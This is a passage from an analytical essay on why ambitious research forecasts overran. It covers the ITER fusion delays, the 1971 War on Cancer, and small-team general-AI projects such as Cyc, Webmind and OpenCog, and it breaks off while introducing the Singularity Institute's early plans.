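The size of the latest delay depends on the milestone. First plasma was delayed by eight or nine years, but running the magnets at full energy was delayed by only three, from 2033 to 2036. Operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel a power station would use, is planned for 2039 on the 2024 schedule.

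Much of ITER's recent trouble was unrelated to plasma. Sözcü reports that leak tests in late 2021 found cracks up to 2.2 millimetres deep in the thermal shield's cooling pipes. Bending and welding had strained the metal, and chlorine left over from silver plating then corroded it. ITER decided to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe and removed an installed section of the reactor for repair. The newspaper puts the extra cost of the delay at about €5 billion. The project's total cost is now about €22 billion, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). That is about four times the roughly €5 billion the partners expected in 2006, before adjusting for inflation.

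Assembly has recently gone better. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that workers had installed the sixth of the reactor chamber's nine sections almost six months early. They lowered the seventh into place in late November, and Voltgrid News says that ITER expects to install the last by early spring 2027. That date would be ahead of the official 2024 schedule but behind the end-of-2026 goal that Techniques de l'Ingénieur reported earlier in the year. Lifting heavy parts into place is the kind of work that Armstrong and colleagues call grind, and the crew had done it six times before the seventh section.

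### Progress behind the missed dates

Fusion research made progress even though it missed its predicted dates. ZETA reached 5 million degrees in 1958, and typical tokamaks in 1976 had ions at 6 to 17 million. In 1996 the American tokamak TFTR passed 460 million, well above what a reactor needs. The triple product of the best tokamaks grew more than a thousandfold between the late 1960s and TFTR's record that year.

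Then the records stopped. In Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 update, TFTR still holds the tokamak record for the triple product, and JET, a European machine in England, still holds the one for energy gain, set in 1997. JET released more total energy in 2021 and 2023, but with a gain of only 0.33 and 0.37. Those experiments were meant to prepare for ITER, not to set a record. The long pause fits the funding explanation fairly well, because the next big step needed a larger machine and ITER was late.

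Laser fusion, a different method, broke even first. The National Ignition Facility in California fires lasers at a small capsule of fuel, and on 5 December 2022 a shot released 1.5 times as much fusion energy as the lasers delivered. Wurzel and Hsu explain that this ratio, called the gain, met the US National Academies' definition of ignition, which requires a gain above 1. An August 2021 shot had set off a spreading burn in the fuel, but its gain was below 1. By April 2025, eight shots had achieved a gain above 1, and the highest was 4.13.

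This definition ignores the electricity the lasers use. EnergyNow (2023) reports that the 2022 shot produced about three megajoules of fusion energy from about two megajoules of laser light, but that producing the light took some 300 megajoules. On those figures, the shot returned about 1 per cent of the energy the facility drew, and even a gain of 4.13 would return about 3 per cent.

Lasers may have got there first partly because of their larger budgets. PPPL's table shows the United States spending more on this kind of fusion than on magnetic fusion from 1996, and nearly twice as much by 2000. Most of that money came from the nuclear weapons programme, which wanted the results for its own purposes.

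### Today's dates

The old joke is that fusion is always thirty years away. In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) offers a version based on sixty years of briefings: the reactor was ten years away when the programme was ten years old, twenty when it was twenty, and so on. Takeda (2023) checked the idea against published estimates and found that pessimism peaked in the 2000s and then eased. He told Gizmodo that the average estimated wait had fallen to 17.8 years, from 28.3 two decades earlier.

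Takeda calls this progress, and it is, but the wait shrank by 10.5 years while about twenty years passed, so the expected date still slipped by about nine and a half years. He is also the chief strategist of a fusion company, and the recent optimism may partly reflect who is now making the estimates.

Private firms give some of the earliest dates. Helion, an American company, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of MIT, said in 2025 that it would start its test tokamak in 2027 and hoped to run a power plant in the early 2030s. Investors take such plans seriously; private fusion companies raised nearly $9 billion between 2021 and 2025, according to a survey cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy*. The US government's June 2026 road map also aims for commercial fusion within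 about a decade, but *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity* (Marshall, 2026) notes that the administration's budget would cut fusion funding by about $40 million.

The firms' measured results are much further behind. Techniques de l'Ingénieur reports that in February 2026 Helion became the first private company to show measurable fusion of deuterium and tritium, at 150 million degrees. That is hot enough, but temperature is only one of the three quantities and does not measure gain. Wurzel and Hsu also examined tests by General Fusion, a Canadian company that heats plasma by squeezing it. In the best test, density rose almost 200-fold, but the plasma lost heat so quickly that the peak ion temperature rose only from 600 to 629 electronvolts, or about 7 million degrees.

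Helion's promise will be unusually easy to check, because the company named a customer, a product and a year. To keep it, Helion must go from measurable fusion to selling electricity in about two years.

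## The War on Cancer and setting goals for a problem not yet understood

In 1976, ERDA's planners could list what a fusion reactor had to achieve. Congress had earlier chosen 1976 as the target year for conquering cancer, although nobody could have written such a list for cancer. The people who had campaigned for that date got most of the money they asked for, so their promise is easier to judge than the fusion plan.

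### A cure for the bicentennial

Mary Lasker, a New York philanthropist, led the campaign. She had lobbied Congress for medical research since the 1940s, and her husband had died of cancer in 1952. Her closest scientific ally was Sidney Farber, a Boston doctor who had pioneered drug treatment for childhood leukaemia.

In December 1969 the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer, a group Lasker had founded, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement addressed to President Nixon. The committee quoted Farber's belief that "we are so close to a cure for cancer" and said the country lacked only the will, money and planning that had put Apollo 11 on the moon five months earlier. It asked why the country shouldn't try to conquer cancer by the nation's 200th birthday, in July 1976, and make the disease as rare as smallpox or polio. The committee also reported that drugs could cure 4 of about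 200 types of cancer.

According to Rettig's *Cancer Crusade* (1977), Luke Quinn, a lobbyist who worked for Lasker, wrote the advertisement and originated the official goal by asking a friend in the House of Representatives to introduce a resolution calling for a national crusade "to be accomplished by 1976". Both houses adopted it unanimously in 1970. Rettig found that nobody in Congress, the cancer organisations or the scientific community spoke up to call the date preposterous.

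The date was a target taken from the calendar, and Farber's claim was a conditional estimate without figures, though others did give figures. In an oral history held at Columbia University, Lasker recalled that a White House adviser asked the drug company executive Elmer Bobst what the effort would cost, and that Bobst estimated about half a billion dollars. Senator Ralph Yarborough remembered experts telling him years earlier that a billion dollars a year would lead to an understanding of cancer's cause and cure within a decade.

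That last figure, ten years and $10 billion, is the campaign's clearest estimate of research effort. It was too low for money as well as time. The National Cancer Institute, the main federal funder of cancer research, has since spent well over $10 billion even in 1970 dollars, though more slowly than the experts wanted.

### What Congress promised

Yarborough's committee appointed a panel of scientists and prominent citizens under Benno Schmidt, a New York investor. In late 1970 the panel proposed an independent cancer agency modelled on NASA. It also wanted the annual budget to rise from $230 million to between $800 million and $1 billion by 1976. Rettig describes the budget request as a matter of "choosing the appropriate set of round numbers".

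*The National Cancer Act of 1971* was much more cautious than the campaign that led to it. Congress declared that new scientific leads "may significantly advance the time" when doctors could prevent and treat cancer better, but set no date for a cure. An earlier Senate bill had referred to a national programme "for the conquest of cancer", which the final text changed to a programme "against cancer". The Act also kept the cancer institute inside the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, but let the institute's director send his budget straight to the president.

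In *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program* (1971), Nixon cited the atomic bomb and the moon landing as triumphs of management. A few paragraphs later he warned of a wait "of unknown and possibly anguishing duration", a phrase his Surgeon General had used before the Senate two months earlier. The public mostly remembered the first, more optimistic message.

Congress authorised $1.59 billion over three years, and by 1976 the institute's annual budget had reached about $760 million, close to the lower end of the panel's request. Rettig put spending at about four times its level before the Act. Prices rose by roughly half between 1970 and 1976, so the real increase was closer to threefold. The National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars*, however, describes the money as hardly lavish and barely keeping up with inflation during the 1970s. Still, the cancer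 campaigners came much closer to getting the budget they requested than the fusion planners did, and a lack of money can explain little of the missed date.

### Newton's laws and childhood leukaemia

Many scientists objected to the comparison with the moon landing because Apollo's engineers already knew the physics they needed, while nobody knew what made a cell cancerous. Sol Spiegelman, who directed cancer research at Columbia University, compared an all-out search for a cure with trying to reach the moon "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity".

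Robert Marston, the director of NIH, gave a more specific reason for doubt. At a Senate hearing in March 1971, Claiborne Pell asked him whether an Apollo-sized effort begun ten years earlier would have conquered cancer. "Absolutely no," Marston answered, because "we would have put the money in the wrong areas". If Marston was right that the most promising areas in 1971 were ones nobody would have picked in 1961, a detailed ten-year plan written in 1971 was likely to go wrong in the same way.

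These critics also had interests to protect. Marston stood to lose his largest institute to the proposed agency, and university scientists depended on NIH grants. But they were right that scientists did not yet understand the basic biology of cancer. This was their main factual claim, and the advocates did not really dispute it.

The advocates replied that doctors can often treat a disease before they understand it. Their best example was Farber's own work. Between November 1947 and April 1948, he and a colleague gave the drug aminopterin to 16 children with acute leukaemia. Ten of them improved for a time, according to *Dr. Sidney Farber (1903-1973)*, and most of those ten had been critically ill. Doctors later learned to combine drugs. Median survival for children with acute leukaemia rose from four months before chemotherapy to three years in many clinics by the 1970s. Today about nine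 in ten children with the most common form live at least five years.

The reply was right about treatment, and it is a good argument for testing drugs without waiting for a complete theory, but it is a much weaker argument for setting a date for a cure. Even in this unusually successful case, more than twenty years of work had given most children extra years of life but cured only some of them. Leukaemia cells also circulate in the blood, where drugs reach them easily, whereas most adult cancers are solid tumours. The drugs of 1971 could do little for solid tumours that had spread. Kenneth Endicott, the first director of the institute's chemotherapy programme, had predicted in the 1950s that "the complete cure" was "almost sure to follow".

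One member of Schmidt's panel made a forecast that proved far more accurate. Without estimating dates, he said the present belonged to the surgeon and to some extent the radiologist, the intermediate future to the chemotherapist, and the long-term future perhaps to the immunologist and the geneticist. He got the order about right, since drugs that target particular mutations and drugs that help the immune system attack tumours became important treatments after 2000.

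### What nobody knew in 1971

Cancer begins when damage to a cell's genes lets it multiply without restraint. Some of these genes normally make a cell grow, and a mutation can turn one into an oncogene, which is permanently switched on. In 1976, the year of the hoped-for cure, a group led by Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus in San Francisco showed that a cancer gene carried by a chicken virus was an altered copy of a gene found in healthy birds. This suggested that normal cells already carry the potential for cancer. Researchers identified the first oncogenes in human tumours in the early 1980s.

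Other genes, called tumour suppressors, hold growth back, and usually both copies must fail before they stop doing so. Alfred Knudson proposed this in 1971 based on the ages at which children developed a rare eye cancer, but researchers didn't isolate the gene until 1986. The most commonly mutated gene in human cancers, p53, is also a tumour suppressor, but until 1989 many scientists thought it was an oncogene, which has the opposite effect.

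Doctors in 1971 already knew that cancer was many diseases. Rettig counts nearly a hundred varieties, classified by the organ and cell type in which they start. Later genetic work showed that this classification was far too simple. Two lung tumours can look the same under a microscope but depend on different mutations, so a drug that shrinks one may do nothing to the other. Tumours also evolve during treatment, because the few cells that resist a drug survive and multiply.

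The money did help uncover this biology, though partly by accident. *Federal Support of Cancer Research* (McKenzie 1971) reports that Congress had raised the institute's 1971 budget by about $50 million, mostly to search for viruses that cause cancer in people. Viruses turned out to cause only a minority of cases, but studying animal tumour viruses led researchers to oncogenes, which matter in nearly all human cancers.

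The advertisement defined success as making cancer almost nonexistent in about six and a half years. Nearly 57 years had passed by October 2026 without that happening, so the overrun ratio is at least 8.6. This ratio is of little help in understanding the estimate's real fault, which was that it didn't rest on a known list of the work required. If a planner expects a bridge to take two years and it takes four, she has the right list of jobs but the wrong durations, and doubling her estimate fixes it. Doubling the cancer estimate would have moved the cure to 1983, and tripling it to 1989, but neither date would have been any better founded.

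The estimate was meaningless in a way that no multiplier could correct, because "the cure" required different work for each cancer. Doctors could cure most testicular cancer by about 1980, after they began using the drug cisplatin. Childhood leukaemia took longer, and pancreatic cancer still kills most patients within a year or so of diagnosis. The ratio of actual to estimated time differs for each disease, and nobody in 1971 could have said which cures would come soonest, because that depended on genes nobody had found.

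### Deaths since 1971

The usual measure of progress is the age-adjusted death rate, which is the rate a country would have if its mix of ages stayed the same. Without this adjustment, the rate rises as people live longer, because cancer is more common in old age. In federal mortality statistics, the American rate was about 199 deaths per 100,000 people in 1971, rose to about 215 in 1991, and was back to roughly its 1971 level in 2000. The American Cancer Society (2026) reports that the rate fell 34 per cent from its 1991 peak to 2023. That puts it at about 142, nearly 30 per cent lower than in 1971, when Nixon signed the Act.

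The society also estimates that the fall has averted 4.8 million deaths that would have occurred at the 1991 rate. The National Cancer Act deserves only part of the credit. In high-income countries as a group, the age-adjusted death rate fell by 27.3 per cent between 1990 and 2023, according to *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023*. But other countries used American research, so the comparison can't show how much the Act contributed.

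*Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) attributes the fall in American cancer mortality largely to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. Goddard and colleagues estimated in *JAMA Oncology* in 2024 that these changes averted 5.94 million deaths from lung, breast, bowel, cervical and prostate cancer between 1975 and 2020. Less smoking accounted for about 57 per cent of them, screening for 23 per cent and better treatment for 20 per cent. Treatment's share across all cancers is probably somewhat higher, because these five don't include leukaemia or lymphoma, where treatment has improved greatly.

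The largest gain therefore came from reducing smoking, which scientists had identified as a cause of cancer before the war on cancer began. Schmidt's panel knew about smoking, but estimated that quitting would eliminate only 15 per cent of cancer deaths. Later estimates are closer to 30 per cent. Lung cancer also explains much of the rise before 1991, since it usually appears decades after people start smoking.

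Treatment may be catching up. *Trends in Mortality Associated With Ischemic Heart Disease and Screenable Cancers* finds that men's death rate from lung cancer fell by about 2.3 per cent a year from 1999 to 2011 and by about 4.4 per cent a year from 2012 to 2024. New drugs introduced in the later period probably explain part of the faster fall, although the long decline in smoking was still reducing deaths.

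### Bailar and Smith's verdict

In 1986, when the cancer death rate was still rising, the statistician John Bailar and Elaine Smith published "Progress Against Cancer?" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found that the age-adjusted rate had risen by almost 9 per cent between 1962 and 1982. They concluded that the country was "losing the war against cancer", called decades of work on treatment a "qualified failure" and argued for more research on prevention.

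Cancer specialists often preferred to cite survival after diagnosis, which was improving. Bailar and Smith distrusted that measure for good reason. Suppose a man will die of a tumour at 70 regardless of when it is found. If his doctor finds it at 67, he survives three years, but if a screening test finds it at 63, he survives seven and counts as a five-year survivor. Screening can also raise survival figures by finding slow tumours that would never have killed anyone.

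This is a reason to be careful with The Philadelphia Inquirer's (2026) report that seven in ten patients now survive at least five years, up from half in the mid-1970s. Some of the improvement is certainly real. The American Cancer Society's *People are now living longer after a cancer diagnosis* shows that five-year survival for lung cancer that has spread to distant organs has risen from 2 to 10 per cent since the 1990s. Better treatment is a more likely explanation than earlier diagnosis, since the comparison is between patients diagnosed late.

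Bailar returned to the question in 1997 with Heather Gornik, in "Cancer Undefeated". The death rate had begun to fall, but in 1994 it was still 6 per cent higher than in 1970. They thought new treatments had been largely disappointing and again recommended prevention. By their own measure, the earlier rise has since reversed, and they underrated what treatment would eventually do. Their advice on prevention looks good, since less smoking and more screening accounted for about four-fifths of the deaths averted in Goddard's estimate.

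### Later deadlines

Health agencies and charities kept setting dates after 1976.

| Goal | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conquer cancer (Congress, 1970) | 1976 | Death rate slightly higher than in 1970 |
| Halve the 1980 death rate (National Cancer Institute, mid-1980s) | 2000 | Down about 4 per cent |
| Halve the 1990 death rate (American Cancer Society, 1996) | 2015 | Down 26 per cent |
| End suffering and death from cancer (National Cancer Institute, 2003) | 2015 | About 596,000 Americans died of cancer that year |
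| Halve the death rate in 25 years (Cancer Moonshot, 2022) | 2047 | Open |

Andrew von Eschenbach, then director of the National Cancer Institute, repeated the mistake of 1970 when he set the 2003 goal, which no plausible result in twelve years could have met. The halving goals also failed, but people could learn from them, because anyone could calculate from public statistics that the American Cancer Society had achieved about half of what it aimed for.

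President Biden's 2022 target has the same form. Blum notes that the name "Cancer Moonshot" refers to Apollo 11, so the old comparison is still in use. Halving the cancer death rate in 25 years requires a fall of about 2.7 per cent a year. The average fall between 1991 and 2023 was 1.3 per cent. At that pace, the rate would drop by only about 28 per cent by 2047 and would not halve until the 2070s. Meeting the target therefore requires progress to roughly double in speed. New treatments might achieve this, but past results give no reason to expect it.

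### Goals that don't need a cure date

Carl Baker, director of the National Cancer Institute, described a more sensible approach at the 1971 hearings. When Senator Edward Kennedy kept asking whether he had a comprehensive plan, Baker said his institute ran structured programmes where it could define its objectives clearly, and used a looser approach where the science was less developed. Kennedy was dissatisfied, but Baker's distinction is close to the one between grind and insight. A manager can reasonably set a date for testing a thousand chemicals, or for offering a screening test to every woman over 20. She can't set a date for discovering why cells become cancerous, though she can decide how much to spend on finding out.

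Smaller goals also make failure more informative. The institute's plan for 2000 included cutting adult smoking from 34 per cent to 15 per cent or less, but about 23 per cent of adults still smoked that year. That shortfall identifies one place where the plan fell behind, and a government can respond with taxes or advertising bans, whereas a missed cure date doesn't show what to fix. For basic research, a useful goal might be to settle a question, such as whether viruses cause most common cancers. A clear "no" would count as success, because scientists would know to look elsewhere.

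The promise of a cure helped put cancer on the agenda, and the resulting money paid for discoveries that patients now benefit from. A politician could fairly argue that the goal of understanding cell growth better would not have inspired a newspaper campaign. But the Act passed without a date for a cure, and the House had approved its version by 350 votes to 5, so promising a date was probably unnecessary by then.

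The National Library of Medicine concludes that the campaign raised hopes of breakthroughs that it couldn't meet, which weakened Lasker's influence and added to public scepticism about medical research. Schmidt later chaired the panel that monitored the cancer programme for the president. *How vision and leadership shaped the U.S. National Cancer Institute's 50-year journey* describes his report for 1977, the year after the promised victory, in which he asked for patience and constant support.

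## Small teams that promised general AI, from Cyc to Webmind and Novamente

Congress set a date for conquering cancer without a list of the work it would take, but Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had such a list for machine intelligence. In 1984 he joined an industry research consortium in Texas to start Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by typing it in. A year later his team published an estimate of the labour. Around 2000, several independent builders also thought general AI was close and had theories about what was left to do.

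### Cyc's estimate

Lenat had earlier written two programs that made discoveries. The first started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb. It rediscovered prime numbers but soon ran out of interesting things to try. The second could also invent new rules of thumb, but it stalled too. Lenat concluded that people don't stall this way because they can draw analogies from a huge stock of everyday knowledge. He later summed up his theory as "Intelligence is ten million rules."

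Much of this knowledge rarely appears in print. Someone who reads that Napoleon died on St. Helena and that Wellington was saddened assumes that Wellington was still alive and heard the news. Cyc's staff had to write down such facts, and the general principles behind them, in a formal language that a program could reason with.

In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) planned to start with about 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, each of a different type. Between ten and fifty lightly trained workers would then add the remaining 30,000 or so, mostly by copying a similar entry and editing it. Assuming each worker finished one paragraph a day, the team estimated that this would take about 150 person-years, within a project of roughly ten years.

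People more often quote a 1986 figure of 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. It reached print secondhand, and other accounts put the labour at no less than 1,000 person-years and probably twice that. *Obituary for Cyc* (mjtsai, 2025) quotes Yuxi Liu, who researched the project's archives and puts the total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

| Estimate | Person-years | Overrun ratio for effort |
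|---|---|---|
| Data entry only (1985) | 150 | At least 13 |
| Whole project, as usually quoted (1986) | 350 | At least 5.7 |
| Whole project, in other accounts (1986) | 1,000 to 2,000 | At least 1 to 2 |

These ratios are lower bounds because Cyc never reached its aim of learning by itself. The estimate of 150 person-years comes from the original document, but it leaves out the researchers' own work, so the ratio of 13 overstates the error. If Lenat estimated 1,000 to 2,000 person-years, the effort so far doesn't show that he was wrong. His ten-year estimate was much less accurate, with a ratio of at least 4 by 2026.

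The estimate for the number of rules was even further off. Thirty million is 120 times 250,000, though the two figures may not count the same thing. Counts from around 1995 range from 400,000 "significant" assertions to a million.

### A threshold that kept moving

Lenat (1995) described the hand-written knowledge as a critical mass that would let Cyc gather more by reading and machine learning, starting in the mid-1990s. Once it had caught up with what people know, it would run experiments to find out more. He also recalled that he and Mary Shepherd had begun with "little chance of success". They were more hopeful in their 1985 article, which is better evidence of what they believed at the time.

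Lenat's estimate of the critical mass grew as the project went on. In 1991 he expected Cyc to reach it in 1994 or 1995, with about 10 million facts. In 2001, with 1.5 million assertions entered, he hoped that internet volunteers would bring the total to 100 million, about as much as a typical person knows, by 2007. In the early 2020s Cyc had less than a third of that.

Lenat tried to check how much knowledge he needed. The computer scientist Alan Kay multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts each and got 900,000 concepts. Marvin Minsky assumed that people learn four concepts an hour until they are 21, and got about 800,000. Both men were estimating how much people know, so the closeness of their figures didn't show how much a program needs. Nobody had evidence about how much a program must know before it can learn the rest by itself, or whether any amount would be enough.

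Entering the knowledge was mostly routine, laborious work, and it went fairly well. The team entered 30 million assertions in 2,000 person-years. At 2,000 working hours per person-year, that is eight minutes per assertion, compared with the 80 minutes per rule the team had once allowed. Many later assertions were probably simpler, but slow data entry clearly wasn't the main obstacle.

The Cyc team had underestimated how much insight it still needed. In 1985 Lenat and colleagues assumed that AI researchers had long understood enough about representing knowledge and drawing conclusions from it. Around 1990 they had to replace Cyc's formal language with a more expressive one and re-enter much of their work. Their general reasoning program was also too slow, so they eventually wrote more than a thousand specialised ones. Getting a program to read was harder still, because it has to work out which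 of many possible meanings a sentence has before it can store the sentence as logic.

Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, thinks Lenat at first saw the main problem as how to search for correct inferences. He also thinks Cyc showed that logic alone isn't a good enough framework for describing the world. Wolfram has an interest in this conclusion because he sells a rival way of encoding knowledge, but the team's own rewriting supports it.

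The 1985 plan included a good test. The team expected the number of new common-sense entries needed to fall from dozens per article to about one for every ten articles. If that didn't happen, they would need new tools or a new way to organise the knowledge. The number of assertions kept doubling about every six years, partly because customers wanted specialised knowledge.

A lack of money explains little of this. American companies paid for Cyc's first decade, government agencies for most of the second, and customers for much of the rest. Lenat turned the project into a company, Cycorp. About ten years later, Wood reported in *The Cost of Common Sense* that it had 54 employees, and remarked that most venture capitalists would have given up long before.

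Lenat eventually declared Cyc more or less done. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that a new company, Lucid, was bringing it to market. Lucid was working with the Cleveland Clinic on finding patients for clinical studies, with a chain of reasoning to justify each choice. This was a sensible product, but it was much less than what finishing Cyc had meant in 1985.

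Large language models, which are trained to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, later picked up a great deal of common sense without a hand-built foundation. The 1985 team had written that "there is no way to finesse this". They were right that programs of their time could get almost nothing from raw text, but wrong to think that only hand-coding could change that. In 2023, shortly before his death, Lenat argued with the psychologist Gary Marcus that language models need Cyc's kind of explicit reasoning to be trustworthy. That may be true, but Cyc would then be a supplement to models that learned to read without it.

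### Webmind, Novamente and OpenCog

Ben Goertzel, an American mathematician, co-founded the company later called Webmind in New York in the late 1990s. He thought of a mind as a web of patterns that emerges when many simpler processes act on one another, so his programmers wrote many interacting software agents and spread them across many computers. Goertzel thought the design for a first version, "Baby Webmind", was mostly complete, and that people would then teach it as they teach a child.

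Webmind employed more than a hundred people at its height. It spent roughly $20 million, some of it on commercial tools for predicting markets and sorting documents. Investors stopped funding the company after the dot-com crash, and it closed in 2001 without producing a Baby Webmind. Goertzel blamed the loss of funding, but he also came to think the software had been too slow and complicated. He and several colleagues started Novamente, a much smaller company whose software had a more compact design.

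In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really, Really Try". (The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines smarter than people start to transform the world faster than people can follow.) The ten years ended in 2016, but Novamente never had the resources of a large laboratory, so Goertzel can reasonably say that his condition was not met. Novamente's best-known demonstration was a virtual dog that learned tricks such as fetching.

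He and his colleagues released much of the software in 2008 as OpenCog, a project that anyone could contribute to. A later roadmap predicted human-level AGI around 2020. By then the developers were starting to rewrite the system under the name Hyperon, because the old version had become hard to use and scale.

Novamente and OpenCog were both based on a theory called "cognitive synergy". Each combined several methods, including probabilistic logical reasoning and a search for useful small programs, around a shared memory, so that when one method got stuck, another could help. For example, a logical reasoner facing too many possible steps could use patterns found by another method to choose among them. If this worked, the builders would only need to finish known components and connect them, which sounds like a job for a good engineering team.

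Nobody has shown that the components help each other enough to produce general intelligence. The systems also had no way to absorb knowledge on anything like the scale of a language model. Goertzel has argued that partial versions may perform poorly even if the full design is right, because synergy appears only once all the pieces work together. He could be correct, since an engine with one missing part may not run. But a builder who accepts this argument loses most of the evidence he could use to correct his estimate along the way. Lenat's team had at least written down what slow progress would look like.

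### Peter Voss and Hugo de Garis

Peter Voss, an entrepreneur from South Africa, founded Adaptive AI in Los Angeles in 2001. He thought AI researchers were wasting their time on narrow skills and should build a core that could learn any skill. He thought this core needed a fairly short list of abilities, including forming concepts and learning continuously from a few examples, and that training would then bring it towards human level. In the 2000s he expected human-level AI within about ten years.

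By the end of that decade the company's main product was software for answering business phone calls. Voss later returned to general intelligence with another company, Aigo. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), he and Mlađan Jovanović attributed the lack of AGI to too little funding for projects aimed directly at it and to the field's attachment to statistical methods. Voss's list may describe real features of human intelligence, but his short descriptions hid most of the difficulty. The phrase "forms concepts," for example, covers much of what AI researchers have been trying to achieve since Dartmouth.

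In 1993 Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher working in Kyoto, set out to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. His method was to generate many small neural networks at random, keep the ones that did best on a task, vary them and repeat. His team planned to join thousands of these evolved networks into a brain for a robot kitten.

De Garis believed that earlier neural networks had failed to behave intelligently because they were too small. Igor Aleksander, a British specialist in neural networks, replied that the problem was puzzling for reasons other than size. The special computer built for the project could hold at most tens of millions of neurons, and it never ran a working brain. De Garis moved to a Belgian laboratory that went bankrupt in 2001, then to universities in Utah and China, and retired in 2010 without having built a billion-neuron brain.

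De Garis was partly right about size. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable connections, and larger networks have generally performed better. Connections are not neurons, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But he planned to evolve modules separately and assemble them by hand, so someone had to know what each module should do. Engineers now train a large network as a whole, mostly with a method that researchers already had in the 1980s, using vastly more data and faster computers than he had.

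### Why the remaining work looked small

Each of these builders believed that other AI researchers had missed one main ingredient. Lenat thought it was knowledge, Goertzel the interaction of several methods, Voss a core that could learn anything, and de Garis the number of neurons. They expected that once this ingredient was in place, the system would improve through learning, teaching or sheer size. The Singularity Institute had a similar expectation for its seed AI, which was meant to start below human level and redesign itself.

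A theory like this shortens an estimate because the builder counts only the work the theory calls for. Lenat could count encyclopedia articles, but if his theory left out something essential, his estimate of 150 person-years left out the work needed to supply it. No safety margin could have fixed this, as with the cancer campaign's target, though Lenat's list made his estimate look much better founded.

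Selection also tends to make founders' estimates too low. Suppose a hundred researchers each have a theory of intelligence, and their estimates of the remaining work range from ten person-years to a million. Only those with low estimates have much reason to start a small company, so founders tend to be those who underestimated most, even if the hundred estimates are about right on average. Investors and volunteers probably strengthen the effect by preferring projects that expect results soon. A founder's confidence is therefore weak evidence that the work is small.

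Still, a wrong theory can be worth testing. Cyc tested whether a very large set of hand-written facts would let a program learn for itself, and the result was informative. The builders were wrong to predict when they would reach the full goal before they had evidence that their approach worked.

### Would more money have helped?

Goertzel and Voss both make a reasonable point about money. Their teams were tiny compared with the laboratories that later built large language models, and they spent much of their time on commercial work. A fair test of their designs would have needed stable funding for many years.

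But the later success of neural networks suggests that a few million dollars more would not have been enough. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A good desktop computer in 2006 could do perhaps ten billion a second, so it would have taken about a million years to do the same training. BlueGene/L, the fastest supercomputer that year, would have taken more than thirty years. No small company could have bought enough computing power to meet a ten-year deadline, whatever tools it used.

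The comparison with language models doesn't refute Goertzel's estimate, because his design was supposed to need much less computation. Nobody can rule out such a route to AGI, but his estimate depends on an advantage he hasn't demonstrated. SingularityNET, which he founded in 2017, raised about $36 million that year by selling digital tokens. Much of its early effort went into a marketplace for AI services, so it wasn't a clean test of his AGI design. Cyc received far more support over a longer period, and nothing in its record suggests that more money would have supplied the missing ideas.

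The explanation about tools is stronger, though it counts against the estimates. Webmind's builders replaced their software after a few years, and OpenCog's developers did the same. Cyc's team had to change its formal language. Choosing and building the right tools was part of the work, so a good estimate would have allowed for several attempts.

### Better dates than plans

The builders broadly expected AGI to arrive early in this century, and that expectation is holding up better than their plans. Around 2000 many AI researchers avoided the subject, and Goertzel, Voss and their colleagues adopted the term "artificial general intelligence" partly to separate their goal from ordinary AI research. Machines can now hold conversations, write software and solve difficult mathematical problems. People disagree about whether this amounts to AGI, but the idea that AGI might arrive in the first decades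 of the century no longer looks eccentric.

In March 2024 Goertzel said that human-level AGI might plausibly arrive within three to eight years, or between 2027 and 2032. He still thinks language models need to be combined with other methods, and Voss is still working on an alternative to them. AGI could arrive within Goertzel's range even if both men are wrong about the method.

Shane Legg's forecast clearly illustrates the difference between predicting when AGI will arrive and planning how to build it. He worked for Goertzel at Webmind and for Voss at Adaptive AI, and in 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory. At the end of that year he gave 2025 as the most likely date for human-level AGI and 2028 as the average of his forecast. In late 2025 he still gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. His forecast drew on the growth of computing power, so it could still hold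 if any particular design failed.

A sceptic can object that people who keep predicting AGI in about ten years will eventually be right. That is a fair criticism of Goertzel's early dates and a reason to give him only partial credit now. It applies less to Legg, who has kept his date nearly fixed for more than fifteen years.

If AGI arrives in 2030, Goertzel's 2006 forecast of ten years will have an overrun ratio of 2.4, which is lower than Simon and Newell's ratio for chess. The ratio for effort would be far higher, because thousands of researchers and many billions of dollars will have gone into a job that he thought a small company could lead. In that case, his forecast would have been reasonably good for guessing the decade but badly misleading for setting a research budget.

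## The Singularity Institute's plans to build Friendly AI, 1999 to 2005

Goertzel and Voss tried to build general AI through companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, then about twenty, thought a charity should do it. He explained how in *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a long web document that he revised until 2001. The charity opened in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute. It soon added the goal of making the AI Friendly, yet its estimate of the staff it needed fell over the next five years.

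### A deadline set by another technology

Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He wrote that this was the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies, "not the most likely date". He most feared nanotechnology, meaning machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including weapons and copies of themselves. He expected governments and others to turn it into weapons quickly, and he thought the resulting war might kill everyone. He hoped that an AI much smarter than people could prevent this if it was built before nanotechnology.

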